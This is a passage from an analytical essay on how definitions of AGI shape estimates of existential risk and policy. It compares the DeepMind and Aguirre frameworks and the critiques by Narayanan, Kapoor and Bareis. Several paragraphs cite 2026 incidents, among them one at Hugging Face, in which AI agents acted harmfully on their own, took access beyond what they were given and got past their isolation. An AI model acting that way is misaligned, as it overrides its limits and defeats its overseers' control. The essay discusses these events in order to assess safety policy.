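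None of the incidents came close to severe harm, so they are poor evidence for the second premise, that the abilities of systems at Level 1 or 2 make an existential catastrophe possible. They are better evidence for the third and fourth premises, because systems took harmful action by themselves and the barriers around them failed. Someone who had filled in the table of premises before July 2026 might reasonably have responded by raising their estimate of the chance that safeguards fail for Competent or Expert AGI from 20% to 40%. That would raise the contribution of those systems from 0.3% to 0.6% and bring the total to 2.6%.

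These incidents would also make it a mistake for developers to wait until Level 4 to worry about systems acting against their wishes. A small break-in by a weak system can reveal a flaw in the safeguards that a stronger system could exploit far more effectively.

### Autonomy as part of the definition

DeepMind leaves autonomy out of its definition of AGI. Aguirre includes it because he thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, the three properties he takes the letters A, G and I to stand for. In his view, people are so effective because they have all three, and a machine with all three could replace them entirely.

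Aguirre distinguishes three kinds of AGI:

| Aguirre's term | Ability | Autonomy | Closest level on DeepMind's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | A range of tasks at an average human level, sometimes better | Not specified | 1 or 2 |
| Partial AGI | Most tasks at the level of a human expert | Significant but limited | 2 or 3 |
| Full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond | Works without help or oversight | 4 or 5, with full autonomy |

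His examples of weak AGI include o1 and Claude 3.5, two language models from 2024. By that standard, AGI already existed when he wrote. A reader who combined the first row's date for AGI with the third row's warning about losing control would wrongly conclude that companies were already selling AI that people could not control.

Including autonomy in the definition of AGI also changes the figure for "the risk from AGI". In the earlier example, there is a 20% chance of exceptional AGI. If developers give the system full autonomy in half of those cases, and the risk is 18% with full autonomy and 2% without it, the average risk is 10%. Someone using Aguirre's definition, which requires full autonomy, would report a 10% chance of AGI with an 18% risk. Someone using DeepMind's scale would report a 20% chance with a 10% risk. Both would get a total risk of 2% from exceptional systems after the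 first person added the 0.2% from systems without full autonomy.

Aguirre's definition is useful because it identifies something developers can choose not to build. He wants them to make "Tool AI", which would be very capable but would lack at least one of the three properties and stay under human control. He also proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. He would make developers strictly liable for any harm caused by systems that combine high levels of all three properties, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from such claims.

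The drawback is that a definition requiring autonomy can leave out dangerous systems. A system that only answers questions isn't a full AGI in Aguirre's sense, but a terrorist could still use its answers. Users can also add autonomy later by connecting a model to software that lets it act in a loop, so a system that wasn't an AGI when its developer tested it might become one a week after its release. Besides the dangers of autonomy, Aguirre fears that AI will spread the ability to make weapons of mass destruction and give a handful of companies enormous power, and he says many of the risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted.

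Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider autonomy central to the governance of AI agents, but they grade it separately from generality. They argue this helps determine how much oversight each system needs. A regulator using their approach could set strict rules for an autonomous system with a fairly narrow range of skills, without first deciding whether it was an AGI.

### Does AGI bring risks of its own?

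The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea behind all these calculations, that reaching AGI would mark a change in the level of danger. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects on the world, whichever definition of AGI people use. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone who saw the first nuclear test knew that the weapon worked, but no comparable observation could show that a company had built AGI, and businesses and governments wouldn't know from an announcement what to do next.

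Part of their argument is that a new technology changes the economy only as people adopt it, which they expect to take decades because organisations have to rearrange their work and learn where the technology can be trusted. An AI system that could do most jobs on the day of its release would therefore not replace most workers that year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is more important for existential risk. Capability is what a system can do in principle, while power is its ability to change the world, which depends on the access and authority that people give it. They think that warnings about misaligned AGI confuse the two. They deny that we can infer much about the third and fourth of the four premises from the first. They would rather keep powerful systems under control than try to determine when a system becomes an AGI.

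The break-ins of 2026 make this distinction harder to maintain. A system that is good at hacking can take access that nobody gave it, so more capability can mean more power. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people provided the computers, connections and permission the agents needed to run, and that better isolation is the kind of control they recommend. The disagreement is therefore about how well people can restrict a system that outperforms them at computer security. If they can do it reliably, the chance that safeguards fail needn't rise much between Level 2 and Level 4. Otherwise, a high level of capability is itself a warning, whether or not the system is called AGI.

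Their argument also allows for abrupt changes that don't depend on adoption. A person who used AI to make a biological weapon wouldn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. But that danger comes from a particular ability, so it doesn't show that AGI as such is a milestone.

### Does talk of existential risk distort policy?

Other critics object to the focus on existential risk. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a point of no return. They argue that this literature neglects the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on, and that it draws regulators' attention away from harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

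Some of their criticism is about definitions. Many of the papers identify dangerous AI by an inner state such as consciousness or self-awareness. One paper separates AI's short-term effects from its long-term ones at the point when machines become conscious. A claim with such a premise can't be tested, but neither DeepMind's scale nor the four premises above depend on consciousness.

Bareis and colleagues also point to a problem with measuring extinction risk in the usual way, by multiplying the loss by its probability. The loss is so large that the result depends almost entirely on a very uncertain probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction corresponds to 8 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Existing evidence can't establish which probability is closer to the truth, yet a government might spend ten times as much on the first as on the second.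 The 2.3% in the example above has the same weakness. The calculation shows how the premises fit together, but the result is no more reliable than the guesses used to produce it.

Their claim about policy is less convincing. They cite a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction. They also cite a Californian bill, which the governor rejected, about catastrophic harm from models "not yet known to exist". These examples show that the idea reached politicians, but not that regulators dropped other work because of it. They also write that JD Vance's ties to technology investors helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But in February 2025 Vance, as vice president, told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Two months later, Axios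 reported that governments' interest in the risks had fallen significantly.

The review also has a limited range. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before DeepMind published its plan and before the break-ins of 2026. They included only peer-reviewed work, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their findings are a good reason to check the premises of any claim about existential risk, but don't show that every such claim is as weak as the ones they reviewed.

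Some measures also address both present and future harms. Better isolation of AI agents would have protected Hugging Face in 2026, and it would also help guard against a more capable system later. Other measures address only one. Research on supervising a system far more capable than its overseers does little for someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased program.

### Planning without an agreed definition

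Google's view that its safety plan doesn't need a strict definition of AGI fits the four premises quite well. A company can work on the fourth premise, for example by restricting what its agents can access, without a definition or a date for the first. If the safeguards are stronger than necessary for the next model, the company loses some money and time.

A level of AGI works less well in rules that more than one party has to accept. Legg told Axios that AI "can and should be regulated". According to NDTV, Hassabis has called for an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects. Such a body would need a rule for deciding which projects to inspect. Governments could base that rule on a list of dangerous abilities or a limit on computing power instead of a level of AGI, but they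 would need to agree on it before it produced a result that a company wanted to dispute.
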